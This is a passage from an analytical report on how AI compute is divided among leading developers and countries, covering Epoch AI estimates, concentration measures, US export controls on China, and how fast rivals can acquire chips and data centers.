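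They illustrate this with METR's measurements of the length of tasks that AI can complete. Their frontier developer roughly triples its spending each year from the release of GPT-4 in March 2023, while the meek developer's budget stays fixed. On their assumptions, the frontier developer's advantage on one-hour tasks would shrink from about 12 percentage points in 2030 to under 3 in 2033. Over the same period, the length of the tasks it could complete half the time would grow from about 40 times the meek developer's to about 200 times.

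Which measure matters depends on the use. Any cheap smartphone can now beat the world chess champion, so more compute adds nothing for someone who only wants to beat humans. In a match between two chess programs, the stronger one still has an advantage. Even a tiny lead is enough to win a contract that goes entirely to the best model. AI research probably involves both kinds of task, since a lab gains little from perfecting a routine script but a great deal from an agent that can run a long project unaided.

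### Who gains when training becomes more efficient

The "meek models" result relies on better algorithms helping everyone equally, but some, like the Transformer, give larger gains to developers who use more compute. Epoch AI's article on software progress cites experiments from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) that compare the Transformer with the LSTM, an older design. The Transformer needed 6.3 times less compute for the same result in small experiments, and 26 times less at 30 times the scale. The paper attributes 88% of the efficiency gains it studied, on a logarithmic scale, to innovations whose benefit grows with compute.

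A developer with more compute can gain more from an idea that everyone knows. The size of this effect at the frontier is uncertain because the largest experiments used about 100,000 times less compute than the models to which the estimate is extrapolated. In Fogelson and colleagues' model, such innovations have the same effect as faster growth in the leader's spending. On measures with an upper limit, they delay convergence but don't prevent it.

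Even when an improvement helps everyone equally, it does two things at once. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, call these the access effect and the performance effect:

- **Access effect:** reaching a given level of performance becomes cheaper, so more developers can afford it. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and about $5 in 2021.
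- **Performance effect:** a given budget buys better performance, and this applies to the leader's budget too.

In an example from Pilz and colleagues, a large investor is the first to reach some new capability. A mid-sized company follows, and eventually an individual can afford it too, but by then the two larger players are well past it. The leader stays ahead even though others eventually gain each capability it had first. Pilz and colleagues expect the leader's advantage to shrink where performance hits a ceiling, as it did when programs learned to read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy. Where competitors vie for a fixed prize, as in algorithmic trading, even a small remaining advantage can be worth a lot.

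The access effect may be very fast. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, estimates that the compute needed to match a given capability level halves every two months. At that rate, a rival with a tenth of the leader's compute could match the leader's present models in about seven months without adding chips. This is a serious argument for parity, but the estimate tracks whichever model reaches each level with the least compute, so a typical rival would probably take longer. The estimate also relies on subjective weights for the different capability levels.

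The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, puts open models, which anyone can download, four to eight months behind closed ones and finds that the gap narrowed over two years. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, that lag corresponds to about a two- to fivefold difference in effective compute.

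## How AI compute is divided among companies

The time-lead formula uses the ratio of two developers' compute, which depends on which chips are counted. The count could include the chips a company owns, the chips it rents, or only those it uses for frontier AI, meaning research, training and inference for models at or near the highest level of capability. Google owns far more compute than any AI developer uses, but it rents much of it out and needs some of the rest for its advertising and other products.

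### Who owns the chips

Epoch AI estimates that Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. People often call these companies hyperscalers because they run the largest data centers. Google alone owned about a quarter of the world total, the equivalent of roughly 5 million Nvidia H100 chips, and Meta owned about a tenth.

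The other owners include smaller cloud companies that specialise in AI. The largest, CoreWeave, has about 850 megawatts of data centers in operation, according to Epoch AI. Government-backed projects outside the United States accounted for around 15% of Nvidia's AI sales in 2025, though companies seem to own most of that hardware.

These figures come mainly from chipmakers' sales, so they include chips that buyers have not yet installed. They also count rented chips as the cloud company's, so OpenAI and Anthropic, which rent nearly all their compute, barely appear. Amazon and Microsoft own a lot of compute, but their AI labs seem to be much less advanced than Google's and Meta's.

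A developer can reach the frontier by renting chips instead of buying them, but the owner keeps some control over the chips. Anthropic warned investors that its main suppliers are also its competitors and could "prioritize their own compute needs", as Forlini (2026) reports in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*. The hyperscalers' rising share means that more of the other developers' compute depends on a few companies, though it doesn't mean that the hyperscalers' own AI labs are pulling ahead.

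### Why Google uses less than it owns

Google houses its frontier research in a division called Google DeepMind. Epoch AI estimates the division's compute in four steps:

1. Google owned about 4.98 million H100e at the end of 2025. About three-quarters of this was in its own chips, called TPUs, and the rest was in Nvidia chips.
2. About 69% of that compute was running, or 3.42 million H100e. The rest was still on its way into data centers.
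3. Google has disclosed that about half of its AI compute served its cloud business. Epoch AI assumes that DeepMind's models used about 35% of the cloud half, mainly to serve business customers, and that DeepMind's research and consumer products used about 57% of the other half.
4. The average of those two shares is 46%, which gives DeepMind about 1.58 million H100e.

DeepMind therefore used less than a third of the compute that Google owned. OpenAI, which owned almost no compute, probably used slightly more than DeepMind. The shares in the third step involve a lot of guesswork, and Epoch AI thinks DeepMind could plausibly have had anywhere from a third to two-thirds of Google's running chips.

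If Google had given DeepMind all 3.42 million, the division would have had almost twice OpenAI's compute. Google would have had to take chips away from paying cloud customers, including Anthropic, and from the systems that choose its advertisements. That would have been expensive, but a developer that only rents chips doesn't have that option.

Meta is in a similar position. It owned about 2.31 million H100e, more than OpenAI used, and about 1.72 million were running. Roughly half of that running compute went to Meta Superintelligence Labs, its frontier AI division. Most of the rest was used to select posts and advertisements for Facebook and Instagram users.

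### What the five largest developers used

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (September 2026) gives estimates for the five developers that Epoch AI believes had the most compute. SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, is part of Elon Musk's SpaceX.

| Developer | Compute used, December 2025 (million H100e) | 90% interval | Share of the five-company total |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | 28% |
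| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | 26% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | 19% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | 16% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | 10% |

The estimate for OpenAI has the best support. The company disclosed its power capacity, and its reported $16.3 billion of cloud spending in 2025 implies nearly the same amount of compute, about 1.64 million H100e. The estimate for SpaceXAI has the narrowest interval because most of the company's chips were in two large Memphis data centers that Epoch AI tracks. The estimates for DeepMind and Meta depend on how their parent companies divided their chips, which neither company has fully disclosed.

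Epoch AI's estimate of Anthropic's compute starts from a memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had about 1.4 gigawatts. Epoch AI allows for a larger error here because OpenAI had a motive to make a competitor look small and may also have been wrong. Spending data suggest a lower figure. Anthropic's reported cloud bill for 2025 was $6.8 billion, 42% of OpenAI's, and 42% of OpenAI's compute would be about 0.73 million H100e.

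A single Amazon campus in Indiana, reportedly built for Anthropic, already held about 470,000 H100e. A second Amazon site probably added up to 200,000, and Anthropic rented many other chips from Amazon and Google. A total above 1 million is therefore more plausible than the spending ratio suggests. Anthropic uses many cheaper chips designed by Amazon and Google. It may also have added much of its capacity late in 2025, so its full-year bill would understate what it had in December.

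The comparison between OpenAI and Anthropic also inconsistently counts the compute that cloud companies use to run the two developers' models for their own customers. Epoch AI includes this compute for Anthropic, which pays for it, and it makes up roughly 10% of Anthropic's total. Epoch AI leaves out the compute that Microsoft used to run OpenAI's models. OpenAI neither paid for nor controlled that compute, but including it could raise OpenAI's figure by up to about 25%, from 1.46 times Anthropic's to as much as 1.8 times.

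### How equal the five were

Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squared shares. If one company has everything, the index is 1. If five companies have equal shares, it is 0.2. For the five developers in December 2025,

0.284² + 0.258² + 0.194² + 0.163² + 0.100² = 0.22

Dividing 1 by the index gives the number of equal-sized companies that would produce the same index. Here the result is about 4.5, close to the 5 that an equal split among the five developers would give.

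The uncertainty in the estimates affects the overall split less than one might expect. If DeepMind had 2.55 million H100e, the top of its interval, and the others had their central estimates, the index would rise to 0.24, equivalent to about 4.1 equal developers. The split would still be fairly even, but DeepMind would take the lead, with 1.5 times OpenAI's compute.

The parity argument's missing premise was therefore roughly true of these five developers at the end of 2025. Assuming tenfold annual growth, OpenAI's lead under the time-lead formula would have been about two weeks over DeepMind, two months over Anthropic and five months over SpaceXAI. Anthropic had also been catching up. Epoch AI's central estimates put OpenAI's compute at about 1.8 times Anthropic's at the end of 2024.

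The index covers only the five companies that Epoch AI selected for their size, and it gives small companies little weight. Adding two developers with 50,000 H100e each, one thirty-fifth of OpenAI's compute, would raise the equivalent number of equal-sized developers only from 4.5 to about 4.7.

### The gap to smaller developers

Epoch AI does not yet estimate chip use for Chinese developers, but spending on R&D compute gives a rough comparison. Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion in 2025, according to Epoch AI, and OpenAI about $8 billion. MiniMax and Z.ai reported spending for only part of the year, so their full-year figures in the table are extrapolated at the same rate.

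| Company | R&D compute spending, 2025 | Anthropic's spending as a multiple | OpenAI's spending as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | About $370 million | 11 times | 22 times |
| MiniMax | About $190 million | 22 times | 42 times |

Both companies were growing, so their true totals for the year may be higher. Spending is also an imperfect measure of compute, because companies pay different prices for chips. But price differences would have to be enormous for spending gaps this large to be consistent with anything close to the near-parity among the five.

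Smaller developers also have less revenue to spend on closing the gap. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that China's six leading AI companies together earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do. The claim that AI developers will stay roughly level is therefore much easier to defend for the few largest than for the whole industry.

### Who uses the rest

The five developers used about 6.1 million H100e. Epoch AI estimates that chipmakers had sold about 20 million by the end of 2025. If a chip typically takes one quarter to enter service, about 16 million were running, and the five used about 38% of them. If it takes two quarters, about 12 million were running, and 6.1 million would be about half of them. But DeepMind and Meta would also have had fewer working chips, so the five probably still used less than half.

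Smaller language-model developers and companies that run freely downloadable models use some of the remaining compute. Much of it goes to recommendation systems, image and audio generation, biology and robotics.

This leaves a large amount of compute outside the frontier developers' control. A lagging developer could try to rent some of it, but so could a developer that is ahead. In 2025, OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold while the world's stock of AI chips about tripled, so OpenAI's share grew.

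### Research compute gives a different ranking

OpenAI's total compute includes the chips that serve its roughly one billion users. Epoch AI estimates that the company split its compute about evenly between R&D and inference in 2025, which leaves roughly 0.9 million H100e for R&D.

Anthropic's reported spending on R&D and inference implies that about 60% of its compute went to R&D. Applying that share to its December total gives about 0.7 million H100e for R&D. OpenAI therefore had only about 1.2 times as much R&D compute as Anthropic, compared with 1.46 times as much total compute. The R&D comparison assumes that a dollar buys as much compute for research as for serving customers.

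DeepMind may have had more R&D compute than either of them. Its parent company, Alphabet, reported $16.8 billion in 2025 for a category that is mainly shared AI research. That is close to OpenAI's total R&D budget of about $19 billion, and Google pays much less for its chips than OpenAI pays to rent Nvidia's. Epoch AI takes this as weak evidence that DeepMind used around 1 million H100e for R&D. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that about 40% of Google's compute went to DeepMind's training, which would mean almost 1.4 million H100e. But that would leave only about 0.2 million of DeepMind's estimated total for serving customers, which seems low for a company that puts AI answers into its search engine.

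| Developer | Total compute (million H100e) | R&D compute (million H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | About 1.0, perhaps more |
| OpenAI | 1.74 | About 0.9 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | About 0.7 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | Unknown, at most 1.0 |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | Unknown, at most 0.6 |

Meta could also rank higher on this measure, matching OpenAI's R&D compute if its lab used about 90% of its chips for R&D. SpaceXAI would have stayed behind Anthropic even if it had served no customers.

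These differences are well within the margin of error, so the table cannot establish who led in R&D compute. It does show that OpenAI's first place in total compute may be a poor guide to its rank in research compute. Inference compute still has strategic value, because it earns money and because a developer willing to turn customers away can move some of it to research. Outsiders may soon be able to follow such shifts more closely. In September 2026, Anthropic began publishing three measurements, including compute allocation, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*.

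### What was running in late 2026

Epoch AI's estimates for all five developers stop at December 2025, but spending gives a rough idea of what has happened since. Anthropic spent about $3.3 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first quarter of 2026, $5.6 billion in the second and nearly $10 billion in the third. Over those nine months, it spent more than OpenAI spent on cloud compute in all of 2025.

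OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic would spend about $40 billion a year. That would put OpenAI's spending at about 1.25 times Anthropic's, down from 2.4 times in 2025. The real gap is probably somewhat larger, because OpenAI's spending has been rising too, and its third-quarter spending may have been above its average for the year. Rental prices also rose by about 30% in early 2026, so Anthropic's compute grew more slowly than its spending.

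Some of Anthropic's growth came from a competitor. In May 2026 it agreed to rent all of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data center, which has about 300,000 H100e, and part of Colossus 2. On the December figures, moving 300,000 H100e from SpaceXAI to Anthropic would widen the gap between them from 1.9 times to 4.7 times, with no new chips installed.

SpaceX planned to add 660,000 chips in 2026, which would bring its total in operation close to 1.44 million, according to *Elon Musk's SpaceXAI to add another 660,000 AI GPUs this year* (Morales, 2026). That total is in chips rather than H100e, and it does not measure what SpaceXAI itself can use, since SpaceX now rents compute to both Anthropic and Google.

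Google's supply is also growing quickly. In the third quarter of 2026, the chip company Broadcom shipped TPUs totaling about 2 million H100e, twice as much as in the second quarter and more than OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025. Some of these chips may go to Anthropic, which planned to buy many TPUs this year.

### What the developers have signed up for

AI developers have contracted and planned for much more compute than is now in operation. The table lists contracted, planned and operating compute separately for the two developers with the most information available.

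| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Operating in December 2025 | About 1.4 GW | 1.9 GW |
| Outside forecasts for December 2026 | 5–6 GW | 5–6 GW |
| Signed contracts | At least 14.8 GW since October 2025, plus 1–2 GW from before | Includes a lease on a 10 GW campus |
| Company target | No comparable figure | 30 GW by 2030 |

The 14.8-gigawatt figure comes from a September 2026 count by the news outlet The Information, which 龙 summarises in *IPO前的军备竞赛！Anthropic11个月内锁定5170亿美元算力，但仍落后OpenAI*. Amazon and Google account for 11 gigawatts of that total. The count covers only known deals, so the true figure may be higher. OpenAI leased its 10-gigawatt campus from SB Energy, which belongs to the Japanese investor SoftBank (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank's SB Energy*).

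Anthropic has signed deals for 14.8 gigawatts, while OpenAI hopes to have 30. This roughly twofold difference may overstate OpenAI's lead, because Anthropic may sign more contracts before 2030 and OpenAI may miss its target.

Published totals in dollars are even harder to compare. Forlini puts Anthropic's commitments at $542 billion to $567 billion, based on the October prospectus for its public share sale. *Anthropic's spending exposes AI's profit problem* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) says the company reported more than $895 billion a week later, including about $448 billion that falls before the end of 2030. A large majority of the $895 billion is for infrastructure.

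Anthropic's prospectus causes some of the confusion because it reports commitments in two overlapping categories. At the end of June, the company had $265.6 billion in purchase commitments and $321.4 billion in leases that had not yet started. Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026) points out that adding the two figures would count some deals twice. Each category was between $50 billion and $55 billion six months earlier, so Anthropic's commitments have grown several times over by either measure.

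OpenAI told investors in February 2026 that it expected to spend about $600 billion on compute, and a July presentation raised this to $856 billion (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*). The Information reported a projection of about $750 billion through 2030. The two later figures are well above the $448 billion that Anthropic has committed for the same period, but OpenAI's figures are spending plans, while Anthropic's includes only signed deals.

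Signed contracts also don't guarantee compute. Data centers may wait years for permits and grid connections, and some agreements are easy to cancel. Either side can end the original SpaceX deal with 90 days' notice, and the chips would then go back to a company that competes with Anthropic.

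## How AI compute is divided among countries

The five developers with the most compute at the end of 2025 are all American, so their rough parity doesn't show how other countries compare. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of the AI compute shipped since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. The estimate relies on customs records, which are informative because factories in Taiwan package nearly all advanced AI chips.

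The American share is still rising. It reached 78% of new compute in the first half of 2026, according to *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026). China has about 18% of the world's AI chips by number, but many are weaker models.

An older survey of large chip clusters by Epoch AI put China's share at 15% in May 2025. The fall from 15% to 10% may only reflect the change of method. The survey covered verified clusters, and the Federal Reserve (2026) treats the survey's figures for China as a lower bound. MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026), a bank newsletter, puts the European Union's share below 5%.

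Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* estimates that Europe will have about 2 gigawatts of AI data centers by the end of 2026, roughly what OpenAI alone had a year earlier. It projects almost 21 gigawatts by 2031 if companies and governments carry out most of the projects they have announced.

The Gulf states have announced much more AI compute than they are known to be running. TRG Datacenters' *The World's Top AI Superpowers in 2025* credits the United Arab Emirates with 23.1 million H100e and Saudi Arabia with 7.2 million. The Emirati figure exceeds the roughly 20 million H100e that chipmakers had sold worldwide by the end of 2025, so most of it must be planned. Countries other than the United States and China have together received only about 18% of the compute shipped since 2022, and that share covers Europe and much of Asia as well as the Gulf states.

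### Location, ownership and law

A chip can be in one country, belong to a company from a second and serve a customer from a third. ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, gained access to more than 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips in Norway (Morales, 2026, *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips through Norway*). The data center belongs to Nscale, a British company, and ByteDance's Singaporean subsidiary signed the contract. Norway can tax or regulate the data center, but American export law also applies to the chips.

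The American position in AI compute is at least as strong by ownership as by location. Five American hyperscalers owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, not counting what SpaceX and CoreWeave owned.

The United States requires licenses for advanced chips going to companies headquartered in China, and Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains that this covers their subsidiaries in other countries. Until November 2026, however, Chinese companies could legally rent chips that they could not buy.

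### What holds China's compute down

Since October 2022, the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, tightening the rules in stages. Nvidia designed weaker chips that stayed within the limits. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) reports that about one million Nvidia chips reached China legally in 2024, most of them these weaker models.

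In January 2026, the US government loosened its rules on exporting Nvidia's H200, an older chip about twice as fast as Huawei's best, to China. It now considers license applications case by case. Exporters must show that the processing power they send to China will be at most half of what they ship to American customers, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*.

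Export controls also keep out the machines China would need to make the best chips itself. The Dutch company ASML makes almost all of the world's advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon. Without the newest machines, the Chinese manufacturer SMIC fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimeter, half as many as the TSMC process used for Nvidia's new Rubin chips. Blablová and Rahman estimate that less than 50% of SMIC's chips work, compared with 90% of TSMC's.

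Memory is currently the tightest limit on Chinese AI chip production. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory beside the processor that supply it with data quickly. Chinese companies stockpiled more than 10 million foreign stacks before export controls on them took effect in December 2024. Epoch AI expects this stockpile to run out in 2026. Epoch also estimates that Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, will make about 1.5 million chips this year. Half will use slower memory, only 240,000 will use Chinese HBM, and the rest will depend on stockpiled or smuggled HBM.

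Huawei's 1.5 million chips amount to about 880,000 H100 equivalents. Nvidia will produce about 23 million H100 equivalents, roughly 25 times as much. Huawei's output for the year is about half of the compute that OpenAI alone was using at the end of 2025.

Huawei tries to make up for weak chips by connecting more of them. Nvidia's fastest network links 72 chips, while Huawei already links 384 and plans to link 8,192 by the end of 2026. But all 72 of Nvidia's chips can exchange data at full speed simultaneously. In Huawei's larger system, data moving between distant chips passes through shared connections that can become congested. This makes large training runs harder to organize, and Huawei's software is also less mature than Nvidia's. When the Chinese developer DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei chips, it couldn't complete a run even with help from Huawei's engineers and went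 back to Nvidia.

### How soon that could change

In mid-2025, Blablová and Rahman found that China's best chip was about three times slower than Nvidia's, down from about ten times slower in 2018. Despite this progress, they expected manufacturing and software to hold China back for the rest of the decade. Epoch AI was more pessimistic about China in 2026, forecasting that the country would make much more memory but that Nvidia's chips would improve faster than Huawei's.

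| Nvidia's advantage over Huawei, counting only Huawei chips with Chinese HBM | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Usable HBM | 73 times | 11 times |
| Compute per gigabyte of memory | 2.7 times | 9 times |
| Total compute produced | About 200 times | About 100 times |

In 2028, even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much high-bandwidth memory as China supplied, its output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's. In an optimistic case for 2030, Huawei would produce the equivalent of 12 to 18 million H100 chips, at most 18% of what Nvidia is expected to make in 2028.

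The gap looks smaller when measured by memory bandwidth, the speed at which chips can read their memory. By that measure, Huawei reaches about 3% of Nvidia's output in 2028 rather than 1%. Running models often depends more on bandwidth than on arithmetic. Chinese developers could also help Huawei improve its software by using its chips more, as AI companies in the West did for Nvidia.

These forecasts cover only what China can make. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (December 2026) compares the compute installed in the United States with all the compute Chinese companies can use, including what they rent abroad.

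| American policy | US compute as a multiple of China's, 2027 | 2030, if Chinese chip production grows slowly | 2030, if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let Chinese companies rent from American cloud providers | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Enforce strict controls on chips, smuggling and rental | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

If effective compute grows tenfold a year, a 17-fold advantage in compute amounts to a lead of about 15 months, and a threefold advantage to about 6 months. By 2030, strict export controls combined with fast Chinese chip production would leave the same fivefold gap in compute as lenient controls combined with slow production. Rhodium Group thinks the most likely outcome is an inconsistent policy somewhere between strict and lenient.

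### Smuggling and foreign rental

Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought AI chips equivalent to 660,000 Nvidia H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. That would be roughly a third of the country's compute, which implies a total equivalent to about 2 million H100s.

Every smuggled chip has to leave a legitimate supply chain and then be sold, so Epoch AI estimated smuggling in two ways. The first method starts from allegations of diverted shipments and adjusts for false reports and undetected cases. The second starts from the number of dealers in China and how much they sell. The results overlap substantially.

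China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, as Juniewicz shows in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*.

Renting chips abroad was simpler and legal. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* that US officials were mapping the practice by August 2026, after the Chinese developer Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model. A White House official had accused Moonshot of using banned Nvidia chips and of training K3 on the output of American models. Stan (2026) reports in *White House: Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* that Nvidia's chief executive disagreed.

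Nscale alone has agreements worth about $3 billion with Chinese technology companies, according to EconoTimes' *Nscale Signs About $3 Billion in Compute-Leasing Agreements* (2026). Under one agreement, Tencent plans to lease about 6,000 Nvidia GB300 chips in Indonesia.

### The rule of November 2026

On November 19, 2026, a US rule on remote access took effect. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, or BIS (2026), says it is meant to stop companies from using rented chips to get around the limits on shipped ones. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes its main parts:

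- Anyone supplying advanced AI chips needs a license if they know that the chips will go into a data center that provides "significant" compute to companies with headquarters in China or certain other countries.
- Data centers that already provide such compute have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license. Otherwise they may "face future export restrictions".
- Advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand now need a license too, with an exception for American companies.

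The threshold for "significant" is low, at 12 million units of total processing performance, which multiplies a chip's trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores 1,979 × 8 = 15,832, so about 760 H100s reach the threshold. If a GB300 counts for at least as much as a GB200, Tencent's Indonesian lease would exceed the threshold about twentyfold. The rule adds up data centers that work together as one system, so a provider cannot avoid it by splitting a cluster between two linked buildings.

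Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months. It expects the interval to grow to a year or more if it loses all its overseas compute, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). This is consistent with compute limiting Moonshot's progress, but it is a company's forecast rather than an observed delay, and the US government could grant some licenses.

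Much also depends on enforcement. On November 23 the Commerce Department blacklisted Megaspeed, a Singaporean company under investigation for supplying Chinese customers with American compute. Rhodium Group cites reports that officials had earlier paused the investigation and delayed the listing for months.

A later administration could loosen the rule as easily as this one tightened it, but a law would be harder to undo. The House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 for the Remote Access Security Act, which targets the same kind of rental, according to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift*. Congress could also pass stricter limits on the chips themselves. In the strict scenario of Rhodium Group's forecast, lawmakers and the administration tighten controls together.

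### What a government can do that a company cannot

A developer can outbid a rival for chips, but only a government can use export controls to forbid suppliers worldwide from selling to that rival.

A government can also decide who gets scarce chips first. The think tank CNAS (2026) argues that because factories cannot keep up with demand, the United States has more reason to steer each chip to its most valuable use. The limit on H200 exports already does a little of this by tying what China may buy to what American customers receive.

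A government could use taxes to fund a larger project than any company could. One percent of American GDP is about $300 billion a year, six times what OpenAI planned to spend on compute in 2026. But while chip factories are fully booked, much of that money would go toward outbidding other buyers.

The fastest way to build a huge project would be to combine the compute that companies already have. The next table shows how far this could change the ratios, using figures for the end of 2025. For illustration, it assumes that the largest Chinese developer has 200,000 H100e, a tenth of China's 2 million, because the country's chips are divided among dozens of developers.

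| American project | Compute (million H100e) | Compared with one Chinese developer | Compared with all of China's compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI alone | 1.74 | 9 times | 0.9 times |
| The five largest developers together | 6.1 | 31 times | 3 times |
| Everything the five hyperscalers own | 14.2 | 71 times | 7 times |

The last row includes chips that were not yet running. It also overlaps heavily with the row above because the hyperscalers rent chips to OpenAI and Anthropic. With equally good software and tenfold annual growth, merging the five developers' compute would extend the lead over the Chinese developer from about 11 months to 18.

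Pooling compute makes a country's largest project bigger without adding to the country's total. China could pool its compute too. If it did so while American companies stayed separate, its project would have slightly more compute than OpenAI on paper, but weaker chips and software. If both countries pooled all their compute, the American project would have about seven times as much as the Chinese one, giving it a lead of about 10 months.

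### Obstacles to pooling

An American president could not simply seize companies' AI chips. In 1952, the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman had no authority to seize the country's steel mills during the Korean War without approval from Congress. The Constitution also requires the government to pay for private property it takes. A less drastic option is the Defense Production Act of 1950, which presidents have used to make companies fill government orders first. Using it to redirect most of the country's AI compute for years would go far beyond such orders, and companies would probably challenge it in court.

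The companies could instead pool their compute voluntarily, but an agreement among an industry's largest competitors risks antitrust lawsuits unless Congress exempts it. They would also have to show each other the software that gives them a competitive advantage.

The chips are hard to combine. Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium chips and Nvidia's chips need different software, and they sit in data centers across the country and abroad. A project could run separate experiments at separate sites fairly easily, but spreading a single training run across all of them would be much harder.

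Taking all of the hyperscalers' chips would also interrupt their cloud and advertising businesses. A government that wanted to keep those running could pool only part of the 14.2 million H100e. Half of that total would still be about four times what OpenAI had.

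## How fast a rival can rent, buy or build compute

A compute advantage matters less if rivals can soon match it. How soon they can do so depends on the delivery time, the delay between ordering compute and being able to use it. A few rented chips can be available within hours, while a new chip factory takes about five years.

Epoch AI estimated typical delivery times before the 2026 shortage. The table's second column shows how much a developer must invest before each step becomes its main constraint.

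| Way of getting compute | Developer's investment | Delivery time |
|---|---|---|
| Rent running chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
| Build a data center | About $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Build a very large data center and its power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Add equipment to existing chip factories | About $30 billion | About 2 years |
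| Build a new chip factory | About $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Cloud companies have usually let customers reserve hundreds or a few thousand chips at a few days' notice. That is enough for a training run on the scale of DeepSeek-V3, the Chinese model from late 2024. Developers that need tens of thousands usually have to negotiate for months, and many prefer to buy their own. xAI first tried to work with the cloud company Oracle on Grok 3, then bought its own chips because that was faster. Meta waited six months for 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips.

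Installing the chips probably takes buyers another quarter or two. If so, at least 4 million H100 equivalents (H100e) were waiting to enter service at the end of 2025, more than twice OpenAI's total. A rival with a finished, powered building can skip the slowest part of the process.

### Buildings and power

xAI showed how fast a determined buyer can build. It finished the first phase of Colossus, its data center in Memphis with more than 100,000 H100s, in 122 days. Epoch AI gives one to two years as the usual time for a project of that size. Larger sites take longer. The builder Crusoe expected to need two years to bring its campus in Abilene, Texas, to 1.2 gigawatts, and Meta's Hyperion data center was due four to five years after the company began planning it. Builders can shorten the wait by finishing one building at a time and filling it with chips while they work on the next.

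A developer can avoid waiting for a grid connection by generating its own electricity. Anthropic is reportedly spending $3.4 billion on gas generators with a capacity of 1.7 gigawatts (Lorica, 2026, *There's a catch with smaller AI data centers*). That comes to $2 billion per gigawatt, compared with roughly $35 billion for a gigawatt of Google's TPU chips. But neighbors may object. xAI faces one lawsuit over turbines it allegedly ran without permits and another over noise and vibration.

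Delays at gigawatt projects have also pushed developers toward much smaller sites, according to Uko (2026) in *OpenAI and Anthropic scramble for smaller data centers*. 李 reports in *OpenAI、Anthropic开始“抢小单”！* that Anthropic has looked for sites of 20 to 30 megawatts in Britain and the Nordic countries, and that OpenAI has also looked in the Nordic countries. Both have also held talks about sites in the United States. Jabez Tan of Structure Research says in the same article that getting a few megawatts at a site that already has power is often more practical than waiting for a large block of capacity in one place. Crusoe is also now putting more effort into small data centers.

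A 25-megawatt site with Nvidia's GB200 chips holds about 30,000 H100e, and it takes 40 such sites to match a gigawatt campus. Large training runs need many chips working closely together, but small sites suit inference because separate clusters can answer separate requests. A developer could therefore serve its customers from small sites and free up its big clusters for research.

For a small developer, 30,000 H100e would be a large addition, but it now has to compete with OpenAI and Anthropic for these sites.

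### Memory, packaging and factories

Making more AI chips also takes more high-bandwidth memory and more packaging plants, which join the memory to the processor. Expanding either takes new equipment and sometimes new buildings. The best guide to the delay is the estimate for chip factories, which is about two years. That includes 12 to 18 months for lithography machines to arrive after they are ordered, plus the time to install them and reach full output. Memory makers also use lithography, so two years is a reasonable guess for them. Packaging uses less demanding equipment and can probably expand faster.

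The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips. It announced in January that it would spend up to $56 billion on new capacity in 2026, and its customers were still asking for more, according to Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch*. If the two-year estimate holds, much of that money will not produce chips until 2028.

Building a new chip factory takes longest. TSMC expected construction in Arizona to take about three years, not counting permits and planning. A rival that has to wait for new factories is therefore several years from catching up. But the leader has to wait for them too, and once they open, anyone can bid for the chips.

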